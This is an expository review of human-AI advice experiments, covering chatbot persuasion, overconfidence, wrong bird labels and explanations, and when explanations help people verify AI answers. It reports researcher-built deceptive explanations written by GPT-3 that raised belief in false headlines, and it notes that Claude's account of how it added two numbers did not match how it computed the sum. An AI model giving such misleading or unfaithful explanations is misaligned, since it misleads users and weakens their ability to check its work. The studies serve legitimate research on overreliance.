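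In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had participants choose between two virtual index funds. One was always the better choice because it was cheaper overall, whatever amount they invested (University of Bayreuth, 2026). A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut that share by almost 30. The effect was just as strong when participants learned that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the sale. Paid human advisers also swayed people, but significantly less. Because participants conversed with the chatbot rather than seeing a single answer, the result reflects its persuasiveness as well as people's readiness to accept advice.

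### Effort, anchoring and confirmation

These experiments measured what people did, and they support several explanations of why. One is that following the AI saves effort. In Shaw and Nave's pooled results, the chatbot's accuracy mattered less to people who scored high on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. That fits the effort explanation, as does the finding that people consulted the AI less when money was at stake. But people with only 30 seconds, who had the most use for a shortcut, opened the chat on 49.9% of problems, compared with 53.9% for people with unlimited time. This is weak evidence against the effort explanation, because typing a question also takes time.

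Effort may also explain part of the fall in "I don't know" answers. Marcoccia and colleagues counted blank boxes and random typing as declining to answer. Without AI, a participant on a base payment of £0.30 who did not want to think would count as declining, but with AI they could copy an answer with almost no effort.

Anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a figure that people have just seen, even an irrelevant one, may also explain why people follow wrong predictions. Study 4 of the film experiments is the best evidence that seeing an answer is enough to influence people. Participants saw the AI's advice without asking for it, and "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, much as they did when people chose whether to consult the AI. Neither set of experiments tested anchoring separately by showing some participants the same answer and telling them that it came from a random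 list, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from seeing an answer and how much from believing its source. The size of the effect suggests that belief matters, because people typically move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice, as Marcoccia and colleagues point out.

People may also accept wrong advice because it confirms what they already think. This explanation seems to fit the reasoning problems, where the chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones. Someone who suspects that the ball costs 10 cents has little reason to look further after reading a confident rationale for that answer. Yet people accepted the right answers even more often, although these contradict intuition. Confirmation cannot explain that, but the rationales for right answers may have been easier to check. In the film experiments, people who would otherwise have written "I don't know"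 also seem to have had no answer for the AI to confirm.

### When the errors favour a rare disease

An AI's mistakes can also worsen base rate neglect, people's tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. Suppose 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, 8 of the 10 with cancer will test positive, and so will 99 of the 990 without it. Only 8 of the 107 positive results, about 7%, are correct, though people often guess far higher.

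Von Felten and colleagues studied a related fault in AI by asking 46 people to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They first told participants that colds are extremely common and dengue very rare in Europe. Each person saw 60 patients with each of two AI systems. One system had been trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases. About 90% of the other system's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue too often. The researchers chose the patients so that both systems were right half the time.

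Advice from the dengue-heavy system doubled the odds that people would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced system. As the trials went on, people also chose dengue more often in their first answers, before seeing the AI's advice for that patient. With the balanced system, dengue answers became less common over time. The change in first answers cannot come from copying the advice on the screen, so people seem to have learned from the AI's earlier advice how common to expect dengue to be.

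But the same people mostly resisted the dengue-heavy system's advice on individual cases. They switched to its right answers less often than with the balanced system (average RAIR 0.12 against 0.55) and kept their own right answers more often (average RSR 0.75 against 0.58). Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the bias and began to disregard the advice. Another possible reason is that the patients shown with this system included a disproportionate number of dengue cases, so the right advice was often a diagnosis that participants had just learned was very rare. Rejecting it may have been a sensible use of the base rate. The experiment is better evidence that a biased AI slowly shifts people's expectations than that base rate neglect makes them accept any particular wrong answer.

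### Borrowed confidence

Confidence normally helps people decide whether they need advice. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people asked for less advice when they were sure of themselves and more when the adviser seemed confident. If an AI's fluent answer makes people feel they know something, they lose the doubt that would prompt them to check.

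The rise from 29.6 to 75.9 in the film experiment fits this account, as does a smaller rise in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Average confidence there was 77.0% with the chatbot and 65.3% without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence was not measurably lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which asked about each problem separately, people were no less confident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence* describes a similar result in another study, where people who used AI did better than those without it but overestimated their scores, and paying them did not correct this.

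These findings don't show that fluent writing is the cause. To test that, researchers would have to give people the same answer in polished and in clumsy prose. Marcoccia and colleagues list two other possible explanations. People may trust AI, or they may see less downside to committing to an answer.

AI advice can also lower confidence. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports a 440-person experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld of Ivey Business School. After a short conversation, two players each decided how much money to give the other. Participants predicted what the other player had given them, rated their confidence, and then saw what they believed was an AI's estimate, which the researchers had set above or below the participant's own prediction. Confidence fell after the advice, and fell further among people who rejected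 it.

The experiment also tested whether people's confidence matched their accuracy. Among participants for whom it did, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among participants whose confidence and accuracy were poorly matched. The experiment had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence might have come just from people reconsidering their answer.

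This result probably differs from the film experiment's because people in the money game already had their own answers. Everyone had committed to a prediction, based on a conversation they had taken part in, and the AI always contradicted it. The AI also gave them only a number, without any reasons they could adopt. In the film experiment, many people had no answer about obscure details until the AI supplied one. If this explanation is right, AI advice raises confidence most when people know least, which is also when they are least able to spot a mistake.

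### Is "cognitive surrender" something new?

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour in their experiments cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and treat it as their own judgement. They extend the familiar psychological theory of fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2) by adding AI as a "System 3" outside the brain. They distinguish surrender from the older idea of cognitive offloading, which is the deliberate use of an aid for a particular task, as when someone does a sum on a calculator but still decides what to add up. They also distinguish it from automation bias, another older idea, which they argue covers specific errors people make in response to automated tools, whereas surrender is a broader dependence in which people stop deliberating altogether.

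Trusting a computer over other evidence is different from ceasing to think. A pilot who notices a conflicting instrument and trusts the computer anyway shows automation bias, but has not stopped thinking. The experiments do not measure this difference. Shaw and Nave count a case as surrender if a person opens the chat and follows a wrong answer, and as offloading if the person rejects the wrong answer and solves the problem. Someone who carefully reads the chatbot's faulty rationale and finds it convincing therefore counts as having surrendered, while someone who ignores the chatbot and works out the answer alone counts as having offloaded, even though they delegated none of the work to it.

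The experiments record people acting on a wrong automated answer, which aviation researchers already called an error of commission. Shaw and Nave reasoned that feedback should make this less common if people were judging how accurate the chatbot was. Feedback and payment together reduced it from 80.0% to 57.7%. The remaining 57.7% is not necessarily surrender, since each person saw only a handful of the chatbot's answers and about half of those were right. Shaw and Nave also accept that surrender can be the best policy when the system is better than the person, which makes it even harder to distinguish from sensible reliance by behaviour alone.

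The fall in "I don't know" answers and the rise in confidence add more to earlier research on automation bias than the new term "surrender" does. Automation bias concerns which answer people accept. Marcoccia and colleagues found that having an answer available also changes whether people think they know enough to answer at all. They connect this effect to automation bias and don't treat it as a separate phenomenon. To show that surrender is distinct, researchers would need evidence of how people reached their answers, such as how long they spent on the chatbot's reasons or whether they later remembered its answers as their own.

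## What does a wrong explanation do that a wrong prediction does not?

A wrong prediction does harm when someone follows it. A wrong explanation changes how convincing the accompanying advice is, whether that advice is right or wrong. For example, a birdwatcher can abandon a right answer because an explanation fits the AI's wrong label, or reject a right label because the explanation doesn't match it. In most of the experiments described here, the outcome depended on whether people could notice the error, and they often could not.

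### Twelve birds, four combinations

The Nashville Warbler with three wrong pictures comes from an experiment that Morrison and colleagues published and Spitzer and colleagues later reanalysed. The 136 participants came from birding and conservation groups and from an online panel of people who worked with nature, science or animals. A six-bird test was used to divide them into 83 experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. In the main task, which was harder, experts working without help named just under half of the birds correctly, and non-experts named fewer than one in ten.

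Each person saw only one type of explanation, either written descriptions or example pictures. They named each of 12 birds before and after seeing the AI's label and explanation, and were never told whether they were right. The four combinations of right or wrong label and correct or incorrect explanation came up three times each. As before, an explanation is "correct" if it fits the label, even when the label is wrong.

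Matching pictures made wrong labels much harder to reject. When experts had named the bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong label, they kept their own answer in 57% of cases if the pictures did not match the AI's label, but in only 29% if they did. Experts apparently took three pictures of an Orange-crowned Warbler as good evidence for that label, even when they had just recognised a different bird.

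When the label was right, non-experts who had started with a wrong answer switched to it 26 percentage points more often if the pictures matched the label. For experts, the reported figures imply a difference of about 15 points. So matching pictures made experts accept more labels, both right and wrong, without helping them tell the two apart.

Mismatched pictures also made non-experts less accurate. Half of the labels were wrong, so anyone who accepted them all would have scored 50%. Non-experts scored 49.3% with matching pictures and 36.7% with mismatched ones.

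### Why wrong words misled less than wrong pictures

Errors in the written descriptions had smaller effects than errors in the pictures. Experts kept their right answers 9 percentage points less often when the description was incorrect, whereas they kept them more often when the picture was incorrect. Non-experts adopted right labels only 3 points less often with incorrect descriptions than with correct ones. Their overall accuracy fell from 48.8% to 42.9%, about half the drop that the pictures caused.

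Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people notice a visual mismatch more easily than an error in a written explanation. People can see that a bunting, a chat and a redstart look different without knowing their names. But if an explanation wrongly says that a Cerulean Warbler has a grey head, readers need to know the species or look closely at the photograph to catch the mistake.

The two kinds of error also differed in size. A description counted as incorrect if any part was false, so it could still contain several true details. A set of pictures counted as incorrect only if at least two of the three showed a species other than the one on the label. Spitzer and colleagues therefore advise against comparing the two formats directly. The result shows that one false detail in a short description did little damage, but it is not evidence about the effect of a fluent paragraph arguing for the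 wrong answer.

Morrison and colleagues also varied how assertive the descriptions sounded. The reanalysis leaves this out because assertiveness made no significant difference between experts and non-experts.

### How firm are the bird results?

The results for experts who saw pictures are the most reliable, but even they are based on a modest number of answers. The published accuracy figures imply that these 42 people gave 231 correct first answers in total. Only the correct answers that the AI then contradicted with a wrong label could count towards the 57% and the 29%.

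Non-experts rarely gave a right first answer. The 28 who read descriptions gave 21 in 336 attempts, and the 25 who saw pictures gave 25 in 300. Spitzer and colleagues report that the correctness of the explanation made no difference to how often non-experts kept a right answer, but with perhaps a dozen relevant decisions in each group, the experiment could hardly have detected a difference.

The paper also marks results as significant at p < 0.1, while most studies in the field require p < 0.05. At the looser threshold, about two of its 18 hypotheses would appear significant by chance even if none were true. The main result for experts (p < 0.001) also meets the stricter threshold, but a finding about people who prefer to think in words (p = 0.081) does not. Spitzer and colleagues caution that psychologists dispute whether such "cognitive styles" are a sound measure.

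Spitzer and colleagues report two results for non-experts that are hard to reconcile. When they split the data by format, non-experts adopted right labels more often with correct explanations in both formats. But they describe a plot from their regression, which pools the formats, as showing that non-experts adopted right labels more often with incorrect explanations. The split results fit the rest of the paper better.

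The regression also showed no significant effect of explanation correctness on final accuracy, despite the statement in the discussion that imperfect explanations affect it. Matching pictures could have both a real benefit and a real harm that the regression did not detect, because the two partly cancel out when half of the labels in the test are wrong.

### Right answers with bad reasons

Spitzer and colleagues' mismatched pictures made people reject good labels, and a small experiment with logic puzzles suggests that misleading written explanations can cause the same problem. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence. A mock-up of ChatGPT supplied an answer and an explanation for each puzzle, and the students then chose from four options. The answer was right for 13 puzzles, but for six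 of those the explanation was misleading. In one of these six, the task was to find the odd word out. The AI correctly picked "flowers", but explained that the other words were all colours, when they were all names of flowers.

In an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, students did worse on puzzles where the right answer came with a misleading explanation than on puzzles with a sound explanation. The effect was large, as a randomly chosen score from the soundly explained puzzles would beat one from the badly explained puzzles 79% of the time. Weaker students were affected more, though the researchers identified them by their accuracy in the same experiment. The two kinds of explanation also accompanied different puzzles, so one set may have been harder.

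Cabitza and colleagues call this the "XAI halo effect", in which a bad explanation makes the reader think less of good advice. They contrast it with the "white box paradox", in which a convincing explanation leads someone to accept wrong advice. It is called a paradox because people hoped that explanations would open up the AI's "black box" and so make its users safer. Their experiment tested only the halo effect. The experts who gave up right answers when they saw three matching pictures are a better example of the white box paradox.

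The students' confidence did not differ significantly between the two sets of puzzles. Cabitza and colleagues take this as a sign that students did not notice the bad explanations and were too satisfied with them to check the advice. But the advice was correct, so a student who accepted it without checking would have got the puzzle right. Some students must have rejected the right answer, or followed the explanation to another option, and felt no less sure afterwards. This failure differs from blind acceptance, and a warning to "trust the AI less" would make it worse. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) also lists misplaced distrust of good output among the harms of unfaithful or overly complex explanations.

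### How correct does an explanation have to be?

In practice, explanations are often partly right. Early work on degrees of correctness mostly measured trust, which doesn't show whether people have understood anything. In 2019 Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert asked participants to decide whether a tweet should be published, and varied both the AI's accuracy and the "fidelity" of its explanations. As Spitzer and colleagues summarise it, low-fidelity explanations affected trust when the system was right about 75% of the time. In the same year, Eiband and colleagues found that "placebic" explanations, which are worded like reasons but contain no information, produced about as much trust as real ones.

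*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured people's understanding at four fixed levels of explanation correctness. Its 200 participants saw a series of jagged curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in Class A or Class B. Every Class A curve contained a particular peak and every Class B curve a particular valley, but surrounding random peaks and valleys of similar size made these features hard to pick out unaided. A heat map highlighted the part of the curve that the AI had supposedly used.

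A fully correct heat map covered the crucial peak or valley. For the other groups, the researchers slid it sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch was in the right place. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback, a task on which guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Heat map in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could describe the AI's rule |
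|---|---|---|
| **100%** | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| **85%** | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| **70%** | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| **55%** | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy fell clearly between the 85% and 70% levels. Below 70%, it had little room to fall further, and the researchers could rule out an additional drop of 10 points or more. The difference between 100% and 85% was too uncertain to tell whether accuracy fell there. The pattern suggests a threshold above 70%, but four levels are too few to locate it.

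The averages combine people who learned to predict the answers with people who did not. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did no better than guessing. With heat maps at 70% or 55%, nobody got more than 15 right. Even the people who predicted well did not always understand the rule, and 11 of the 23 described the wrong rule or none. Some people across the four groups wrote only about the coloured areas and never mentioned the curve beneath them.

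People were poor judges of whether they had learned anything from a heat map. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. In the 70% and 55% groups, where predictions were close to guesswork, 40% and 37% still agreed. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their performance only when the heat maps were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately.

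These findings matter for developers, who rarely test explanations on people. They usually compute a correctness score, for example by deleting the parts of a case that the explanation highlights and checking whether the model's answer changes. Baer and colleagues review three earlier studies that compared such scores with human performance on image tasks. None found a reliable link, and in one, people sometimes understood less when explanations scored higher. The explanations in those studies also differed in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden a benefit from correctness.

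The curve experiment removed those differences, and it suggests that correctness scores only loosely predict what people learn. Developers would see a new method that raised correctness from 55% to 70% as progress, even though it would make no noticeable difference to users. But Baer and colleagues set correctness by overlap with a known answer, which is not how most developers compute it. Every group saw a heat map, so the experiment can't show whether poor heat maps were just useless or drew attention away from the right place. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so the results are about understanding rather than reliance. In a separate experiment on architectural styles that Baer and colleagues cite, incorrect explanations also left people worse at the task once they worked alone.

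### Reasons for believing false headlines

A language model can write an explanation that is much more persuasive than a heat map or a list of a bird's features. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested what such explanations add to a wrong label. They had GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for true and false news headlines. For a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an "Abort-a-Palooza", the deceptive explanation described a nationwide bus tour with stops in several cities. The researchers picked the best explanations from several attempts, so the wrong explanations were of fairly high quality.

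The experiment had 589 participants, who made 11,780 judgments. Each person rated 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict, and could then change the rating. About half of the verdicts were wrong. According to the preprint, *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (2024), 289 people saw only a label and 300 saw a label with reasons. The published regression gives these average ratings after the AI's verdict:

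| | Right label | Right label with reasons | Wrong label | Wrong label with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False headlines** | 1.68 | 1.61 | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| **True headlines** | 3.62 | 3.77 | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the damage came from the label. Compared with a right label, a wrong one raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true headlines by 1.01. Adding deceptive reasons raised belief in false headlines and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.25 points each. With wrong labels alone, people still found true headlines slightly more believable than false ones, but the modest extra effect of the reasons was enough to reverse that order.

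Another 610 people judged trivia, such as whether an aircraft's black box is black. Here, deceptive reasons had no significant effect beyond that of the wrong label. The label alone had already moved ratings by more than a point, perhaps because people had few firm views on the subject, and this may have left little room for the reasons to move them further.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing headline ratings by an average of 0.68 points compared with 0.39. This comparison was not in their preregistered analysis plan. It also has a less alarming interpretation, which is that someone who already doubts a false headline can lower their rating only a little when the AI agrees but can raise it a lot when the AI disagrees. The comparison between wrong labels with and without reasons is better evidence because the AI gave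 the same verdict in both groups.

Faulty logic made deceptive explanations less persuasive, but only for false headlines. The researchers classed an explanation as logically invalid if it could be true without the verdict being true. For example, a television network's long support for a politician does not establish that it plans to expand. With valid explanations, wrong verdicts made false headlines 0.92 points more believable than right verdicts did. With invalid ones, the difference was still 0.57 points, so apparently only some readers noticed the faulty logic. For true headlines, wrong verdicts reduced belief about as much with invalid explanations as with valid ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that it takes a better argument to make people believe something false than to make them doubt something true.

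Other safeguards did not measurably help. People who did well on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers were no less affected by the wrong verdicts. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe false headlines when the AI gave deceptive reasons. They rated their own knowledge after seeing the headline, so the rating may measure overconfidence more than knowledge.

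### Plausible reasons with nothing behind them

Reasons don't always make an AI more persuasive, even when people find them plausible. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether ten past Eurovision Song Contest entries had finished first or last. Participants saw the lyrics and heard 20 seconds of each song before guessing. They then saw predictions from "ABBA-cadabra", which was presented as an AI but was a simulation that was right half the time.

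Half of the participants also read what Spillner and colleagues call bogus explanations, which are plausible but entirely unfaithful to how the prediction was made. The researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random, told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most, and asked it to write the explanation. In one explanation, ChatGPT wrote that a line from an Austrian entry showed "determination and perseverance" and that the song would win.

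The bogus explanations did not make people follow the AI more. Seven of the 40 people who read them switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw only predictions, but the difference was not statistically significant. On average, people in both groups switched in 8% of the cases where the AI disagreed with them. The group with explanations happened to do better before seeing any advice (70% right, against 63%), so they had less reason to switch.

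Of the 23 participants who commented on the explanations, most called them plausible to some degree. Nobody pointed out that some explanations praised the singer's delivery, although participants had been told that the AI used only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Median trust was slightly higher in the group with explanations (−0.22 against −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2), but only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire.

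The Eurovision result is compatible with the headline experiment. Participants had heard the songs and formed their own opinions, and few were willing to change them on any AI's advice. When hardly anyone follows the advice, an experiment of this size can't show much about whether giving reasons makes the advice more persuasive.

### When a bad explanation warns and when it lures

People can take a bad explanation as a warning only if they notice what is wrong with it. Anyone could compare the mismatched birds on the screen. Readers can also spot an invalid argument, but only if they stop to ask whether the reason supports the verdict. The main fault in the Eurovision explanations was how they were produced, which nobody can detect by reading a single explanation. The same is true of Claude's account of carrying the 1. An explanation can therefore be completely unfaithful without putting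 anyone on guard, and it is more likely to lure people into following the advice if it fits that advice and sounds reasonable.

Noticing the flaw is of little use to someone who has no better answer. When the pictures looked wrong, experts could return to the species they had first named, and were often right to. Non-experts who distrusted a label could only return to a first guess that was almost certainly wrong, so mismatched pictures lowered their accuracy a lot.

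A visible flaw in an explanation is a reliable warning only if it appears more often with wrong advice than with right advice. In the bird experiment, the researchers paired incorrect explanations with half of the right labels and half of the wrong ones, so mismatched pictures were not evidence of a wrong label. In the logic puzzles, six of the 12 misleading explanations came with wrong answers, while all seven sound explanations came with right ones. Students who became suspicious of the advice therefore had good reason to, even though their suspicion led them to reject some right answers. Neither experiment shows how often flawed explanations accompany wrong advice in ordinary use.

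If an explanation's flaws are unrelated to whether the advice is right, their effect depends on the AI's accuracy. Suppose an expert who names 46% of birds correctly works with an AI that labels 86% correctly, as the bird model did, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 birds, the AI could correct the expert on about 464 and mislead them on about 64. Based on the differences in the bird experiment, if mismatched pictures replaced matching ones, the expert would accept about 70 fewer corrections but keep about 18 more right answers. With an AI that was right only half the time, the expert would accept about 40 fewer corrections and keep about 64 more right answers.

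## Do explanations help people catch wrong predictions?

Researchers originally hoped that explanations would expose an AI's mistakes. If a system calls a film review positive because of a sarcastic compliment, a reader who sees the compliment highlighted can tell that the system missed the sarcasm and overrule it. Early experiments seemed to support this hope. In Lai and Tan's work on fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained its answers. But the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time, so the explanations might have helped just by making people copy its answers more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists eight tasks from earlier studies, and in all eight the AI alone did better than people working with it.

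### An AI no better than its users

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. In pilot tests, people working alone correctly classified 87% of beer reviews and 85% of book reviews as positive or negative. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews chosen for each task. On 20 logic questions of the kind used in law-school admission tests, people scored 67% and the AI 65%. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 completed each version of each task.

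The simplest version showed the AI's answer and its confidence. Other versions added highlighted words for the reviews, or a short argument for the logic questions. Participants learned after every case whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus if they scored above 90%, a score they could not reach by copying the AI.

On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting that answer. Adding explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. Bansal and colleagues reported significance tests for overall accuracy but not for these two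 effects, so the lack of an overall benefit is the firmer result.

Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people's accuracy was 5% higher if they saw explanations than if they saw only the AI's confidence. Most people judged those reviews correctly without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make a few obvious mistakes.

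Better explanations did not solve the problem. One researcher picked out convincing phrases by hand, and the system also showed evidence for the opposite answer when the AI was unsure. On beer reviews, 70% of people who used this version found the AI useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence, but the first group's decisions were no more accurate. In a sample of comments from people who had seen explanations, 9% were about using them to read faster and only 5% about using them to check the AI's reasoning.

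Later studies have mostly had similar results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* describes an experiment with 274 people. Showing them highlighted features, similar examples or both did not improve their reliance on the AI compared with giving them its advice alone. Examples seemed to make the AI easier to understand, yet people who saw them followed more of its wrong advice.

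### Is a check worth the trouble?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh effort against reward. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and accepting a wrong answer costs $5. Checking then saves an average of 50 cents per case. If a check takes 60 cents' worth of time and effort, people are better off skipping it. If an explanation reduces that to 20 cents' worth, checking becomes worthwhile.

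The rule behind this example is to check whenever:

chance the AI is wrong × chance the check finds the error × cost of the error > cost of the check

Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time and each error costs $5. If checking finds every error, a check saves 50 cents on average. An explanation then changes behaviour only if it lowers the cost of a check from above 50 cents to below it. Cutting the cost from 30 cents to 20 makes no difference because people would have checked anyway, and cutting it from 90 to 60 still leaves the check too expensive. If an error costs $10, even the 60-cent check is worthwhile. But if an error costs $5 and the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, a check saves just 10 cents, and people will sensibly skip the 20-cent check too. With the original 10% error rate, if a convincing explanation makes people miss half the errors, the saving falls from 50 cents to 25.

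Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five maze-solving studies with 731 participants in total. A simulated AI chose one of four exits and was normally right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, highlighting the route did not measurably change how often people accepted a wrong exit. The researchers had expected it to help in 25-by-25 mazes, but it made no clear difference there either. With highlighting, people did accept wrong exits less often in 50-by-50 mazes, where finding a route unaided took much more effort. Written directions, such as "left, up, right", described the same kind of route but were harder to follow, and people who read them accepted wrong exits about as often as people who saw no explanation.

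People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The highlighted route had a larger effect than the higher pay (2.47 versus 0.93 in the paper's statistical models). In the last study, people placed a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

In one version of the maze task, the route turned blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw this version, with three wrong answers each. A real system is also unlikely to offer this help, because software that could detect its own illegal move could avoid making it. Even the ordinary highlighted route made errors easier to catch than some explanations would, because every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, which three matching pictures of the wrong warbler would not contain.

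### Can the answer be checked at all?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. A maze is slow to solve, but anyone can quickly check whether a proposed route crosses a wall. They compare this to computing problems whose solutions can take extremely long to find but are quick to check.

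Highlighting text as an explanation can let people check an AI's prediction in one task but not in another. If an AI says that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer. If it calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the AI but not whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

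Some explanations can show that an AI's answer is unreliable without showing what the right answer is. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to distrust the diagnosis, but the patient may still have cancer. Likewise, if an AI's route through a maze crosses a wall, its reasoning has failed, but the person still has to find the right exit. Fok and Weld think such obvious mistakes are rare, because an AI's explanation for a wrong answer is often plausible.

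On this view, an explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful to how the model reached its answer. For example, Claude explained that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. It actually computed the sum differently, but anyone can use the explanation to check that the answer is 95.

Fok and Weld classified 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In the five tasks where the explanations did, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24 tasks, people and AI together did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three, they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and confidence, without an explanation.

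This pattern supports the argument, but Fok and Weld already knew the results when they classified the tasks. Some classifications are also debatable. For example, they put Bansal and colleagues' logic questions in the "not verifiable" group, although a careful reader can check a logical argument. Predicting results in advance would be a better test, and Fok and Weld suggest a way to do this. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, they expect that showing the shortest routes to all three will help enough, but that showing the route to only one will not, because it gives no information about the other two.

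### Costly checks and impossible ones

Both accounts explain why highlighted routes help in large mazes, but they differ on why explanations so often fail elsewhere. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, checking an explanation in those tasks takes about as much effort as doing the task unaided, so people don't bother. If so, clearer explanations or higher stakes should help. Fok and Weld would expect neither to help much if the explanation leaves out what people need to know.

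Both problems can arise together, for example with beer reviews. People took about 17 seconds per review, so an explanation could save them little effort. Some used the highlights to skim, but if the highlights cover only the phrases that support the AI's answer, a skimming reader can miss the sentence that contradicts it.

The difference is clearest when people predict whether a defendant will reoffend, because the outcome depends on future events that nobody can read in a case file. With larger rewards, people might study the explanation for longer, but they still could not confirm the prediction. Under the cost-benefit rule, checking has almost no benefit when it is very unlikely to find an error, even if the check is easy and the reward is large.

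People also sometimes avoid information they could use, which verifiability does not explain. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants reviewed requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to look, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. Money made people more careful in the mazes, where it rewarded right answers. In the loan experiment it rewarded repayment instead, and an explanation that revealed discrimination could have made profitable advice harder to follow.

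### Used cars and two sources of advice

In the 2026 experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations again made advice more persuasive without making errors easier to find. The 240 participants, who had experience buying or evaluating used cars, judged whether each of 16 asking prices was reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and half also read its explanation. Three car experts had decided the correct answers, and the AI was right for 75% of the cars.

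With explanations, participants accepted 74.6% of the AI's right verdicts, up from 69.9% without them, but they still rejected only about 40% of its wrong ones. Fok and Weld would predict this, because a sentence about a car's mileage may explain the AI's verdict without showing what a fair price would be. But the cost-benefit account also predicts little checking, because participants received a fixed £2.50 however well they did, so the experiment doesn't show which account is right.

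The researchers also tested whether people would judge the advice better if they could see what each source of data indicated. Half of the participants saw the overall verdict and two separate ones, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the specifications. They responded only when the two separate verdicts agreed, though the researchers had expected them to take a disagreement as a warning.

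| Photographs and specifications | What people saw | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agree** | Overall verdict only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| **Agree** | Separate verdicts too | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| **Disagree** | Overall verdict only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| **Disagree** | Separate verdicts too | 69.4% | 46.7% |

In this experiment, the researchers chose the cars so that the AI's overall verdict was correct 75% of the time whether or not its separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore not evidence that the AI was right. All the verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake with both kinds of data.

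Participants received no feedback, so they could not have known this. In ordinary use, agreement may well be a sign of accuracy, and it would then be reasonable to find it reassuring. The figures for wrong verdicts are also based on only eight cars whose sources agreed and eight whose sources disagreed. Even so, the results suggest that showing people more of a system's workings can make them less likely to catch its errors.

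### Who reads the explanation?

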